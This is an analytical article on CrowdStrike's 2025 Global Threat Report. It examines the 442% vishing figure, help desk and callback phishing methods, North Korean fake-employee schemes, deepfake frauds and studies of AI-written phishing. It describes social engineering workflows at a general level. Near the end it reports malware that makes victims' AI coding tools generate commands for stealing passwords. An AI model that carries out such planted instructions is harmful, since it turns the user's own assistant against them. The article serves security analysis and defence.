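# CrowdStrike's 2025 Global Threat Report on AI, voice phishing and breakout time

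## What is the report, and how was it received?

CrowdStrike's *2025 Global Threat Report* (2025) is a 53-page review of the cyberattacks that CrowdStrike, an American security company, observed during 2024. The company published it on 27 February 2025 with a press release and a blog post. It covers criminals, government hackers and activists. Its much-repeated figure is a 442% rise in voice phishing (fraud by phone call). The report is annual, and CrowdStrike (2026) announced the next edition, covering 2025, a year later.

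CrowdStrike sells subscriptions to Falcon, a family of security products. Its core is a small program, the sensor, which customers install on their laptops and servers. The sensor sends CrowdStrike a record of activity on the machine and can block anything that looks like an attack. Customers can add protection for cloud services and user accounts, or pay CrowdStrike's staff to look for intruders and clean up after a break-in. Channel Dive, a trade outlet, put the company's fiscal 2026 revenue at $4.8 billion, including $4.56 billion from subscriptions.

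### Where the figures come from

Many of the report's numbers come from data collected by the sensor. OverWatch, CrowdStrike's team of threat hunters, searches data from customers' systems for signs of intruders and warns the customers. The vishing chart, for example, shows intrusions that OverWatch detected. A separate team, CrowdStrike Intelligence, identifies the groups behind intrusions. It also monitors the criminal underground, which is presumably how CrowdStrike counted 4,486 advertisements offering access to hacked organisations. By the end of 2024 this team followed 257 named groups, 26 of them new that year, and more than 140 other clusters of activity. For some events that its own data did not cover, such as a network of more than 5,000 fake accounts on X, CrowdStrike relied on what it calls industry sources.

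OverWatch's counts leave out attacks on organisations that aren't CrowdStrike customers and attacks that nobody detected. Voice phishing is easy to miss because a phone call by itself leaves nothing for a sensor to find. CrowdStrike points out that the malicious activity in such an intrusion may come to light only late, when the attacker runs a program or starts typing commands.

CrowdStrike also didn't publish how many customers or machines each count covers. A rise could therefore come from more attacks, more customers, or hunters who have become better at recognising a technique, and readers can't separate these causes using the published totals. CrowdStrike ranked technology as the most targeted industry for the seventh year running, but readers also can't tell how much of that lead reflects the number of technology companies among its customers.

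### Names and terms

Security companies invent their own names for the groups they follow. CrowdStrike uses two-word names. The second word is an animal that stands for a country or a motive: BEAR for Russia, PANDA for China, KITTEN for Iran, CHOLLIMA (a winged horse of Korean legend) for North Korea, JACKAL for activists and SPIDER for criminals. The first word identifies the particular group. FAMOUS CHOLLIMA is a North Korean group, while CHATTY SPIDER and PLUMP SPIDER are criminal groups that CrowdStrike places in Russia and Brazil. CrowdStrike uses the term "eCrime" for attacks that criminals carry out for money, as distinct from attacks by states or activists.

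Vishing, or voice phishing, means tricking someone by voice call into giving an attacker access, credentials or money. In most of the 2024 campaigns, the callers posed as IT support. Some first sent the victim thousands of spam emails, then called and offered to fix the problem. They asked the victim to open a legitimate remote support tool, such as Microsoft Quick Assist, which lets one person control another's computer.

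In callback phishing, the attacker sends an email, often about a false charge, and the victim phones the number in it. CHATTY SPIDER uses this method, mainly against the legal and insurance sectors, and has demanded ransoms of up to $8 million.

Help desk social engineering means phoning a company's IT help desk and posing as an employee to get a password or login check reset. Help desks usually ask for details such as a date of birth, employee number or manager's name. The callers often answer correctly because much of this information is public and criminals sell the rest. Most called outside the victim's business hours, probably because the real employee would then take longer to notice.

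CrowdStrike does not strictly separate vishing, callback phishing and help desk social engineering. The report's text lists them as separate items, but a diagram of groups that "use vishing for initial access" includes CHATTY SPIDER, whose victims make the calls.

An interactive intrusion is a break-in where a person types commands in the victim's systems instead of relying on automated malware. Breakout time is how long an intruder takes to move from the first compromised machine to another in the same network. In an insider operation, the target hires the attacker's operative, who then works from inside.

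### The headline claims

Generative AI, in the report, means models that produce text, images, audio or video, including the large language models behind chatbots. On AI, phone fraud, fake employees and speed, the opening pages make these claims:

- Vishing attacks rose 442% between the first and the second half of 2024.
- Generative AI "played a pivotal role in sophisticated cyberattack campaigns", helping North Korean operatives to pass as job candidates and state-aligned groups to spread election disinformation.
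- OverWatch responded to 304 incidents involving FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, and nearly 40% of them were insider operations.
- The average breakout time in eCrime fell to 48 minutes, from 62 in 2023, and the fastest breakout took 51 seconds.

CrowdStrike also reported a 150% rise in activity linked to China.

CrowdStrike's documents differ in how much they credit to AI. The report's foreword, signed by the chief executive, contains the "pivotal role" sentence but also calls malicious use of AI "largely iterative and evolutionary at this point". In the press release, CrowdStrike (2025) went further and wrote that AI-driven tactics had "fueled" the 442% increase in vishing. Journalists in a hurry were likely to start from the press release. In a blog post the same day, CrowdStrike (2025) gave the vishing figure in one paragraph and discussed AI in the next, without saying that AI had caused the increase.

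### The commercial interest

CrowdStrike earns more when organisations worry about the attacks it describes. In two pages of recommendations near the end of the report, it advises readers to adopt software that spots misuse of accounts, systems that combine security data from laptops, networks and cloud services, protection for the cloud itself, threat hunting and threat intelligence, all of which it sells. The advice on patching names one of its products, Falcon Exposure Management, and a six-page catalogue follows the recommendations. In an earlier case study of a vishing attack, CrowdStrike says that its Falcon sensor, with the right settings, would have prevented the attack.

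The press release has the same slant. It quotes Adam Meyers, who heads the CrowdStrike division that tracks attackers, as saying that "stopping breaches requires a unified platform", and CrowdStrike markets its Falcon product as one.

The 2025 Global Threat Report includes some advice that would earn CrowdStrike little or nothing. It recommends that help desks check callers by video against a government identity document, and it suggests hardware security keys such as YubiKeys, which another company makes.

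CrowdStrike also uses threat figures in its communications with investors. CrowdStrike (2026) listed two newer threat reports alongside product launches in the highlights of its quarterly results in August 2026. In a CNBC interview that aired on 2 December 2026, chief executive George Kurtz said that almost half of the attacks CrowdStrike had tracked in the previous month were AI-assisted. Thoelcke (2026) reports in *Almost Half of the Cyberattacks CrowdStrike Tracks Are Now AI-Assisted* that Kurtz also cited 58% growth in new recurring revenue during the interview.

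This is a reason to look most closely at the choices the company was free to make, such as which two periods to compare and what to name as the cause. It doesn't make the counts wrong, and few organisations have data on this scale.

### How the press retold it

Some outlets simply passed on the press release. HSToday's *442% Increase in ‘Vishing’ in 2024, New Global Threat Report States* is a near-verbatim copy, including the line crediting AI for the rise. Its only change for the worse is the headline, because the 442% compares the second half of 2024 with the first, and readers will take "in 2024" to mean a comparison with 2023. Alsop (2025), in *442% increase in vishing as GenAI-driven social engineering attacks increase*, used the company's subheading as the headline. Intelligence Community News' *CrowdStrike releases 2025 Global Threat Report* opens with the press release's first paragraph,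 almost word for word.

Journalists who wrote their own articles emphasized different parts of the report. For TechRepublic, Crouse (2025), in *CrowdStrike Security Report*, used a headline ending in "Generative AI Powers Social Engineering Attacks" but did not mention the 442% increase in voice phishing. Alger's (2025) article for Security Magazine, *Vishing attacks increased by 442% in the second half of 2024*, did not mention AI. Its only outside comment came from employees of two other security companies, who gave advice on handling suspicious calls and did not discuss the 442% figure.

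The most useful early article was probably IT Brew's *CrowdStrike sees ‘massive increase’ in voice phishing*, which drew on a call Meyers held with reporters a few days before publication. IT Brew printed the monthly counts for September to December, so its readers could see that the percentage rested on dozens of cases a month. It also quoted Meyers's explanation that technical defences had improved and attackers had turned to people instead. However, it mistakenly gave January's two cases as the total for all of 2024. StateTech's *Government Must Secure Identities as Social Engineering Attacks Increase* (2025) similarly attributed the rise in part to better security software on computers. *Vishing is Calling. Don't Answer*, from ASIS International, an association of security professionals, kept closest to the report. It describes a rise in "vishing intrusions" and discusses AI separately,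 further down.

Other retellings changed what the figures measured. Data Privacy and Security Insider, a law blog, wrote that social engineering aimed at stealing credentials had grown by 442%. That category is far wider than vishing because it includes every email that leads to a fake login page. The same post later quotes the figure correctly. Yadav (2025), in *CrowdStrike 2025 Global Threat Report*, an article for eSecurity Planet, called 48 minutes the "average breach time" and put "51-Second Breaches" in the headline. Breakout time starts once the intruder is already inside, so neither number measures how long it takes to break in. Crouse described an interactive intrusion as tricking a person into "legitimate-looking keyboard inputs", but CrowdStrike uses the term for intrusions in which the attacker does the typing.

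SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike report finds surge in malware-free cyberattacks and AI-driven threats in 2024* (2025) also went beyond the evidence by stating that voice phishing was replacing traditional phishing as a primary way to break into systems. CrowdStrike had written that criminals "began moving away from phishing", and elsewhere called the growth of phone-based attacks a "potential shift". The company published no count of email phishing to compare with its voice phishing numbers.

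A later account by AMTIL (2025), an Australian manufacturing association, is hard to reconcile with the press release. AMTIL attributed to CrowdStrike a statement about attackers "using their own human voices" to deceive their targets, then cited the 442% figure as evidence of how fast such calls were growing. Readers of HSToday and AMTIL therefore saw the same figure but got nearly opposite impressions of AI's role in it.

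### Officials and independent critics

The US House Committee on Homeland Security's *Threat Snapshot*, published on 31 October 2025, cited CrowdStrike for a 150% rise in Chinese cyber espionage but did not use its voice phishing figure. The committee also said that attacks on financial services, media, manufacturing and industry had increased 300%, although CrowdStrike had given a range of 200% to 300% for those sectors.

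Within days, two articles credited CrowdStrike's 150% figure to the House committee. Smith (2025) did so in the headline, *Chinese Cyber Espionage Surges 150%, House Committee Warns*, and MeriTalk (2025), which covers government technology, attributed the figure to the committee's snapshot. Readers of these articles could easily mistake a company's count of its own detections for a government finding.

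Meyers testified before the same committee on 22 January 2025, five weeks before the report came out. That testimony (Meyers, 2025, in *Unconstrained Actors*) dealt mainly with China. No later congressional testimony seems to cite the report.

There is also no substantial independent criticism of the report. Nobody outside CrowdStrike appears to have published a check of how it arrived at the 442% figure. The closest to a critical review is *Some thoughts on CrowdStrike’s Global Threat Report 2025* (2025), a short commentary by Osterman Research, a firm that studies email security. It calls the report "excellent" and accepts most of the findings, including attackers' growing use of generative AI, but raises one doubt and one complaint.

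Osterman Research agreed with CrowdStrike that phone-based attacks were growing but thought it unclear whether they were replacing phishing emails or combining with them. CrowdStrike's own examples suggest they are combining. Callback phishing starts with an email, and in at least four of the six campaigns in which callers posed as IT staff, they used a flood of spam as the excuse for the call.

The complaint was that the report has no section on the kind of supply chain risk that CrowdStrike itself posed on 19 July 2024. A faulty CrowdStrike update disrupted some 8.5 million computers around the world that day, halting work at banks and airlines and causing an estimated $5.4 billion in direct costs. The omission is defensible in a report about attackers, since no attacker was involved, but it matters more for the report's advice. Osterman Research wanted organisations to guard against single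 points of failure as well as intruders, and a customer who follows Meyers's call for "a unified platform" becomes more dependent on one supplier.

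## Did generative AI cause the rise in voice phishing?

Generative AI probably did not cause the rise, judging by what CrowdStrike has published. Voice phishing rose several-fold during 2024, although the count is based on only 315 intrusions. CrowdStrike credited AI in its press release, but gave other reasons instead in the report. It has since reported much more voice phishing, again without naming AI as the cause.

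### The count behind the 442%

The figure comes from a chart of the vishing intrusions that OverWatch detected in each month of 2024:

| First half | Intrusions | Second half | Intrusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2 | July | 11 |
| February | 5 | August | 10 |
| March | 3 | September | 33 |
| April | 10 | October | 55 |
| May | 20 | November | 64 |
| June | 9 | December | 93 |
| **Total** | **49** | **Total** | **266** |

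The second total is 5.4 times the first, an increase of 442.9%. Of the year's 315 intrusions, 245 came after August.

Comparing the two halves of the year was a natural choice, though comparing the first and fourth quarters would have shown a larger increase. The fourth quarter had 21 times as many intrusions as the first, an increase of about 2,000%. The third quarter had only 38% more than the second.

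CrowdStrike also gives a "40% compounded monthly growth rate" for the year. This is roughly right, since going from 2 intrusions in January to 93 in December takes growth of about 42% a month over 11 months. But the calculation uses only those two months, and January's count is so small that if OverWatch had found four intrusions instead of two, the rate would have been 33%. A compound rate also suggests steady growth, but the count stayed around 10 a month from April to August, apart from 20 in May, then more than tripled in September and kept climbing.

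Chance is a poor explanation for the rise, but "442%" is too precise, and "several times as many" is about as much as the data can support. If the intrusions were independent, so that one made another no more likely, the uncertainty would depend only on the two totals, 49 and 266. The standard error of the logarithm of their ratio would be √(1/49 + 1/266), or about 0.155, which gives a 95% range of roughly 4.0 to 7.4 times. Real intrusions come in campaigns, because one gang tries the same trick on many companies in the same weeks, and this widens the range. If they came in clusters of five, for example, the range would be about 2.7 to 10.7 times.

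Growth in CrowdStrike's customer base probably explains little of the increase. More customers would raise the count of every kind of intrusion, and CrowdStrike saw only 35% more interactive intrusion campaigns in 2024 than in 2023.

Closer attention by OverWatch's hunters is harder to rule out as a partial explanation. They have to infer the calls from what happens next, and the updated chart in CrowdStrike's *2026 Threat Hunting Report* (2026) is labelled "intrusions in which vishing was the likely initial access vector". Once hunters know what a new campaign looks like, they will recognise cases that they would earlier have put down to something else, which may have exaggerated the jump in September. Closer attention probably didn't create the jump, since other organisations noticed the same trick. As IT Brew pointed out, Microsoft and two US agencies, the Federal Trade Commission and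 the cybersecurity agency CISA, all warned in 2024 about callers posing as IT or help desk staff.

It also isn't clear whether the 442% increase includes help desk calls, because CrowdStrike doesn't strictly separate them from vishing. IT Brew described the figure as covering both.

### How the attacks work

CrowdStrike describes in detail one attack in which the criminal group CURLY SPIDER used the same method as many of the 2024 intrusions.

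The attack began with a flood of spam disguised as messages from charities, newsletters and financial firms. A caller posing as IT support then gained remote access to the victim's computer through a Quick Assist session. They had to work fast because this access would end with the call.

The caller took 3 minutes and 43 seconds to connect, check that the computer could reach the cloud storage where the group kept its scripts, and download them. The scripts ran for six seconds. They changed Windows settings so that the attackers' software would start with the computer, and deleted traces of the break-in. Six seconds later, the group had its own user account on the machine and could return whenever it liked. In total, this took 3 minutes and 55 seconds.

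OverWatch then blocked the new account. Otherwise the attackers might well have deployed ransomware next, since CURLY SPIDER often works with WANDERING SPIDER, the group behind the Black Basta ransomware.

Nearly all of those four minutes went on dealing with the victim and the connection. The technical work took 12 seconds because the scripts were ready in advance. AI could have helped write them, but CrowdStrike doesn't suggest it did. The rest of the work needed only a believable caller. In many similar cases, the callers used Microsoft Teams accounts from outside the victim's company instead of a telephone.

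Other groups use variations of this method. Once CHATTY SPIDER, the callback phishing group, has a victim on the phone, it gets a remote support tool onto the victim's computer, copies files with ordinary transfer software and emails a ransom demand. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes a 2025 attack by this group on an American law firm. When the firm's firewall blocked the transfer program, the attacker switched to Google Drive within ten seconds.

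PLUMP SPIDER attacks only organisations in Brazil and targets payments instead of files. Its callers pose as IT support, send employees to a website that hosts remote support software, and obtain their passwords. The group then makes transfers from the victim's payment system. It has reportedly also tried to recruit employees.

Calls to help desks are a slightly older technique. SCATTERED SPIDER, another criminal group, has used them since early 2023, and several other groups adopted them in 2024. Some of these groups targeted universities and healthcare organisations, where they stole data or altered payroll details. Once the help desk resets an employee's login, the attackers often register their own phone for future login checks and delete emails that might alert the employee. In one case from mid-2025, within three hours of calling the help desk, SCATTERED SPIDER had copied the database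 that holds a company's user accounts and password data. During that time it accessed only one computer with security software.

### What drove the rise?

CrowdStrike wrote in its press release that "AI-driven phishing and impersonation tactics" had "fueled" the rise, and named CURLY SPIDER, CHATTY SPIDER and PLUMP SPIDER as groups that used social engineering.

The report's four pages on phone-based attacks cover all three groups and never mention AI. Its separate chapter on AI includes an attempted fraud with a cloned voice, but none of that chapter's examples of AI in social engineering involves these groups. The chart probably excludes frauds in which a caller only persuades someone to transfer money, because they involve no break-in for OverWatch to count.

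CrowdStrike's report gives a different explanation, that attackers turned to targeting people partly because security software had become better and more common. This software watches computers for suspicious behaviour, which makes it harder to get malware past it. An attacker can avoid much of this detection by persuading an employee to open a legitimate tool. CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers gave reporters the same explanation three days before the press release, calling humans "the weakest link".

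This explanation is plausible, and the SCATTERED SPIDER case fits it well. It also makes CrowdStrike look good, since the company sells that software. It explains a long-term shift better than it explains a sudden jump in September, because security software didn't abruptly improve that month.

The jump more likely happened because a few gangs had found a trick that worked. In the second half of the year, CrowdStrike saw a marked increase in campaigns that used spam as a pretext, with several intrusions a day. December's total works out at three a day, so these campaigns could make up much of the chart. CrowdStrike didn't break the count down by group or method, which would have shown whether they did.

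There is some evidence that criminals still relied on human callers in 2024. Several groups openly advertised for callers on underground forums that year, usually seeking English speakers who knew remote support software and had run remote sessions. Some also wanted ways to fake the number that appears on the victim's phone. A gang with a convincing AI caller would have much less need to hire people. Criminals also didn't need AI to learn that phone scams make money. In 2023, Americans filed 37,560 complaints about tech-support scams, with losses of about $925 million, according to FBI figures cited by IT Brew.

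Still, there is a reasonable case for the press release's claim. A vishing campaign takes a lot of preparation, much of it writing. Attackers have to draft the callback email, script the call, research the target and prepare commands to run afterwards. A language model can help with all of this, especially when the attackers are working in a second language, and victims and investigators might not notice. CrowdStrike concedes in the report that it has little direct view of how attackers use these models. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), an annual review by Google's incident response company, Mandiant, supports the general idea, reporting that attackers increasingly rely on language models for "hyper-personalized, rapport-building social engineering".

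So AI may well have made some of the 2024 calls easier to prepare or more convincing. But if CrowdStrike can't see how much attackers use AI, it can't know that AI "fueled" a fivefold increase. Better evidence might have been call recordings, tools seized from a gang, or figures showing that vishing grew faster among groups known to use AI. CrowdStrike published no such evidence with the claim. The timing doesn't support the claim either, because criminals could use chatbots as easily in June as in October, yet the vishing count barely changed over the summer.

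### Voice phishing since 2024

Vishing continued to rise through 2025 and the first half of 2026. According to CrowdStrike's *2025 Threat Hunting Report Executive Summary* (2025), there were more vishing attacks in the first half of 2025 than in all of 2024. A year later, CrowdStrike reported that vishing intrusions had grown 134% from 2024 to 2025, and that there were twice as many in the first half of 2026 as in the second half of 2025.

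CrowdStrike didn't publish the monthly counts this time, but we can make a rough estimate from the earlier ones. If the figure of 315 intrusions for 2024 is still correct, there were about 740 in 2025. More than 315 of those were in the first half, so there were at most about 420 in the second half and no more than about 850 in the first half of 2026. These are still small numbers for a company that sends its customers more than 36,000 notifications and alerts a year.

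Customer growth explains even less of this than it did in 2024. All interactive intrusions rose 27% in the year to June 2025. Overall intrusions rose only about 4% in the year to June 2026, although CrowdStrike had by then widened that measure to include automated attacks. Better visibility could explain more, because during 2025 CrowdStrike extended OverWatch's hunting to data from other companies' products. That should help it find intrusions that never reach a computer running CrowdStrike's own sensor.

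Some of the busiest vishing groups of 2026 work that way. Callers from CORDIAL SPIDER and SNARKY SPIDER get employees to open a fake login page on their personal phones, which the company usually can't monitor. The page captures the password and the login code, and the attackers can change what it displays to suit the conversation. They then log in, register their own device and download files from services such as Microsoft 365. SNARKY SPIDER once began stealing data less than five minutes after taking over an account.

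In a February 2026 case, OverWatch began investigating CORDIAL SPIDER four minutes after an employee entered a password on a fake page. It detected the group through the registration of a new device, not through the voice phishing call.

CrowdStrike gives three reasons for the popularity of voice phishing: it gets around security controls, a live conversation persuades people better than an email does, and it leaves investigators little to examine. The company doesn't list AI as a reason. In its description of how attackers use AI, the most common use is generating malicious programs and commands.

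CrowdStrike (2026) focused its press release for that report on AI, which it described in the headline as "Now Embedded Across Modern Adversary Operations". The release also said that vishing had doubled, but it listed the increase under the abuse of trusted logins and didn't connect it with AI. CrowdStrike had made that connection in February 2025. It doesn't seem to have withdrawn the earlier claim, but it didn't use this obvious opportunity to repeat it.

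Data from other companies also point to a real increase. Mandiant found that 11% of the 2025 break-ins it investigated and could trace to a source began with voice phishing. Only software flaws, at 32%, were more common. Email phishing accounted for 6%, down from 14% in 2024 and 22% in 2022. These are shares of cases, so having more clients would not in itself raise them. Mandiant did redraw its categories to separate live conversation from email, so comparisons between years are rough. Still, in Mandiant's cases at least, calls seem to have replaced some phishing emails. This partly answers the question Osterman Research raised in 2025 of whether calls were replacing phishing emails or only adding to them.

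Mandiant's description of these attacks suggests that AI callers played little part in them. It defines interactive methods such as voice phishing by "a live person steering the conversation", and it doesn't regard 2025 as "the year where breaches were the direct result of AI". One of its main examples is a campaign in which callers persuaded employees to approve the attackers' version of a legitimate business application, giving it access to the company's data. Another is the work of Scattered Spider. CyberScoop (2026) called such break-ins a hallmark of The Com, the cybercrime collective that Scattered Spider grew out of.

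Other surveys are less useful for measuring the trend. ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars* (2026) reports on IBM's study of 602 organisations breached between March 2025 and February 2026. Voice or text-message phishing was involved in 17% of the attacks, at an average cost of $5.29 million, but IBM's figure combines calls and texts.

Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), a press release for the telecoms company's large annual study of breaches, says that "mobile social engineering success is up 40%". According to *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), a summary by the security company Positive Technologies, people in phishing simulations fell for calls and mobile messages 40% more often than for emails, so the figure doesn't measure growth over time. The higher success rate gives criminals a good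 reason to use the phone, but it doesn't show how many did.

Voice phishing with synthetic voices does exist. In May 2025 the FBI warned that someone had been impersonating senior US officials in text messages and AI-generated voice messages to get into the recipients' personal accounts. Those were messages, though, and the attacks in CrowdStrike's chart mostly depend on a conversation of several minutes in which the caller responds to what the victim does. None of the cases in CrowdStrike's 2026 chapter on vishing involves a synthetic voice. This is only weak evidence that criminals aren't using them, because investigators rarely hear the calls and an employee fooled by an AI voice might never know it.

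## What evidence did the report give that attackers used AI?

The best evidence in CrowdStrike's report that attackers used AI comes from job applications. North Korean operatives used AI to invent candidates for software jobs, and companies hired some of them. The other evidence is weaker because CrowdStrike seems to have learned secondhand of the two deepfake frauds it describes, it quoted an academic study misleadingly, and it mostly had to guess from the style of a script or web page whether AI had written it.

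### Fake employees

The group that CrowdStrike calls FAMOUS CHOLLIMA places its operatives as software developers at large companies in North America, Western Europe and East Asia. The scheme works like this:

1. The operative takes a stolen or invented identity and creates a LinkedIn profile for it, with AI-written text and an AI-made photo.
2. In interviews, many of the candidates give answers that seem to come from somewhere else. CrowdStrike thinks a language model probably supplies them.
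3. The new employer sends a laptop to an accomplice in the US, who runs a "laptop farm" of such machines. CrowdStrike found farms in Illinois, New York, Texas and Florida.
4. The group installs remote management tools on the laptop, so the operative can work from abroad.
5. The operative collects a salary, which is usually the aim. Some also steal code or other intellectual property, and at least one left a backdoor in the employer's cloud systems.

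On the 2024 evidence, AI helped only with the first two steps. The laptop farm depends on an accomplice with an American address.

About 120 of the group's 304 incidents in 2024 were insider operations. In its other main activity that year, members posed as employers and sent blockchain developers a coding test that contained malware. CrowdStrike doesn't connect those attacks with AI, so not all 304 incidents can be counted as involving AI. It also doesn't say how many of the roughly 120 insider operations involved AI.

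In the foreword, CrowdStrike gives the scheme as its first example of AI's "pivotal role" in 2024, but in the chapter on AI it says that the operatives used AI tools "occasionally" to deceive recruiters. In a later summary, *How adversaries are using GenAI for social engineering attacks*, CrowdStrike was less sure about the interviews, saying only that "it's possible" the group used AI to produce answers.

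AI could be "pivotal" even if operatives used it "occasionally", because an operative who gets through one interview with its help may draw a salary for months. But to show that AI was pivotal, CrowdStrike would need to know how often applicants succeeded with it and without it. That would be hard to find out, because CrowdStrike probably sees most of these people only after a company has hired them.

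CrowdStrike expected the scheme to continue in 2025, partly because government indictments had made little difference to it. In a press release that August, CrowdStrike (2025) said that North Korean groups had infiltrated more than 320 companies. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 120 or so insider incidents, because it counts companies and CrowdStrike didn't say what period it covers. CrowdStrike also said in the release that FAMOUS CHOLLIMA used generative AI to "automate every phase" of its insider operations, including deepfake interviews.

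Six months later, the *2026 Global Threat Report* changed "every phase" to "several phases". It names ChatGPT, Gemini, GitHub Copilot and VSCodium among the group's tools, although VSCodium is a code editor, not an AI model. Operatives altered images to create false identities, ran several accounts at once through messaging services with AI features, and used coding assistants to do the work their employers had hired them for.

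The coding assistants may matter most, because operatives who can do the job keep getting paid. They are also the use of AI that CrowdStrike could most plausibly have observed directly, if the operatives ran them on company laptops with its sensor installed.

Incidents involving the group rose 109% in 2025, to roughly 635 if CrowdStrike counted them the same way as the year before. This is good evidence that the scheme grew while its operatives were using more AI, but CrowdStrike hasn't shown how much of the growth came from AI.

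### Two deepfake frauds

Both of the deepfake frauds in the report appear to have happened, but there is no sign that CrowdStrike investigated either of them.

The first case cost a company $25.6 million. In February 2024, Hong Kong Free Press (2024) reported that, according to police, a finance employee had joined a video conference in which everyone else was fake. The fraudsters had copied the real people's faces and voices from public video and audio. The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* reported that the scam began with a phishing email from someone posing as the chief financial officer at the UK head office. In May, Fortune (2024) identified the company as Arup, a London-based architecture and design firm, and reported that the employee had some early suspicions but set them aside and made 15 transfers.

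Police also said the fraudsters had recorded the video in advance and that it involved no dialogue with the victim. So the case shows that a deepfake can help steal a great deal of money, but not that AI could keep up the kind of conversation a vishing call needs.

The second case was a failed attempt in May 2024 to impersonate a chief executive with a cloned voice. CrowdStrike cites "industry reporting" and doesn't name the company, which was probably the advertising group WPP. According to Marketing Beat's *WPP CEO’s identity usurped by deepfake scammers* (2024), the fraudsters opened a WhatsApp account with a picture of Mark Read, WPP's chief executive, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with another senior executive. There they played a clone of Read's voice alongside YouTube footage of him. TechInformed reports that they also posed as Read in the meeting's chat window and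 asked the executive to set up a new business, in an attempt to get money and personal details.

Two cases can't show how common such frauds were, but Hong Kong's police count gives a rough idea. The city's security chief told legislators in June 2024 that police there had recorded three deepfake cases since the previous year. In one of them, The Standard reported, a gang swapped faces to apply for online loans and took HK$200,000, about a thousandth of Arup's loss.

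### The phishing study

CrowdStrike also cites a 2024 study in which 54% of people clicked a link in AI-written phishing emails, compared with 12% for "likely human-written" ones. The report leaves out the study's most relevant comparison, with emails written by human experts, which also had a 54% click rate.

The study is *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 101 people, mainly around universities, told them to expect targeted marketing emails, and randomly divided them into four groups. The 12% comes from a control group that received ordinary spam, which the researchers had taken from their own inboxes and toned down until email programs stopped blocking it.

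The experts sent the same email to all 25 or so people in their group, offering research jobs to students from any discipline. For the AI emails, a program built on GPT-4o searched the web for each participant's work and interests, and another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote an email tailored to them. For a fourth group, people could correct the AI's work before the emails went out, but this made almost no difference (56%).

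The gap between 54% and 12% therefore mostly reflects the difference between a carefully targeted email and ordinary spam, and doesn't show that AI writes better phishing emails than people do. CrowdStrike says in the same paragraph that language models write phishing emails "at least as well as humans", which fits the study better. But in its later summary, CrowdStrike dropped the word "likely" and wrongly claimed that AI emails were "vastly outperforming" the "human-crafted" ones.

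The groups were also small, with about 25 people in each. At that size, a click rate of 54% has a 95% range of roughly 35% to 72%, so AI could have been considerably better or worse than the experts. *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026), a journal version of the study, reports the same click rates for the same 101 people, so it doesn't add a second test.

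A much larger experiment found that the human did better. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, sent phishing emails to 7,741 staff addresses at a German university as part of its security training. Personalised AI emails did much better than generic ones, but a phishing researcher who wrote by hand, using the same kind of public information, did better still:

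| Type of email | Heiding and colleagues | Czybik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, by people | 12% (adapted spam) | 4.1% |
| Generic, by AI | not tested | 3.7% |
| Targeted, by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Targeted, by AI | 54% | 10.0% |

The difference between the human and the AI in the larger study is statistically significant, although the human group had only 100 people. The study probably understates what criminals could do with AI, because the researchers used fairly small models that they could run on their own hardware. In a small trial, ChatGPT produced better profiles of the targets. The university had also warned its staff that a phishing exercise was coming, which should have lowered all the click rates.

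More personal information didn't always make AI-written phishing more effective. Czybik and colleagues found that people with the most information online were the least likely to click. The model tended to paraphrase long profiles and lose the telling details. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 180 American workers and found that the odds of someone saying they would click rose 28% with each added layer of workplace detail, but wrong or vague details made people suspicious. Nobody in that survey received a real phishing email.

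AI's clearest advantage is its low cost. In the German experiment, the researcher spent seven minutes on each email, while each AI email cost about three cents. At the click rates above, getting one click took about half an hour of an expert's time or 30 cents' worth of AI. Heiding and colleagues found a similar gap, with 34 minutes of human work per target compared with about four cents for AI.

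The 2024 study gives good reason to expect criminals to use AI for phishing, and CrowdStrike presents it as showing the "appeal" of language models. But researchers sent the emails, so the study isn't evidence of what attackers did in 2024.

### Malware, propaganda and the report's caveats

CrowdStrike's remaining examples come from the technical side of attacks and from political propaganda. In most of them, CrowdStrike inferred the use of AI from the finished product. For instance, the ransomware group APT INC used a script to destroy data on a victim's machine. CrowdStrike judged that a language model had probably written it, because of how the comments were laid out, its resemblance to scripts that models produce, and the lack of anything similar in public sources. The inference is reasonable, but this evidence can't rule out a human author.

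The report describes a March 2024 spam campaign that spread Snake Keylogger, a common piece of malware, as CrowdStrike's "first confirmed instance" of a criminal using "likely LLM-generated content" in malicious spam. Despite the word "confirmed", CrowdStrike judged the use of AI only to be likely. The criminal group NITRO SPIDER filled decoy websites with AI-generated text and images to hide its malware from anyone who hadn't arrived through its advertisements. In April 2024, someone probably used AI to write an attack on a flaw in Palo Alto Networks' firewall software, but the attack didn't work.

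In two break-ins, intruders tried to access AI models through the victim's cloud account. CrowdStrike thinks they meant to resell the access to other criminals. This suggests there is a market for AI among criminals, but it doesn't show what the buyers would have done with it.

The evidence on propaganda is mixed. The foreword names Iran, China and Russia in its claim about election disinformation. The AI chapter gives Chinese and Russian examples, but its discussion of Iran is about finding and exploiting software flaws. CrowdStrike relied on others for evidence of the main Chinese example, the network of fake accounts on X.

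CrowdStrike acknowledged that AI had "only occasionally" led to an entirely new kind of attack, and that many attackers were probably still learning to use it. Confirmed cases of AI helping to develop attacks on software flaws were rare. CrowdStrike expected more use of AI in 2025, but only with "moderate confidence". It also admitted that it had no direct view of how attackers used AI. This is a serious limit, because an attacker's conversation with a chatbot takes place on the attacker's computer and the AI company's servers, where CrowdStrike has no sensor. It could have missed a lot of AI use, and could also have mistaken some human work for AI's.

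By 2025 some of the evidence was much more direct, because attackers had started putting instructions for AI models inside their malware. FANCY BEAR, a Russian state group, used a program called LAMEHUG against Ukrainian government bodies. LAMEHUG prompted a language model to generate commands for collecting documents and information about the computer. In August 2025, someone hid malicious code in software packages that developers download. The code used the victims' own AI tools, such as Claude and Gemini, to generate commands for stealing passwords and cryptocurrency. CrowdStrike responded to the attack at more than 90 affected customers.

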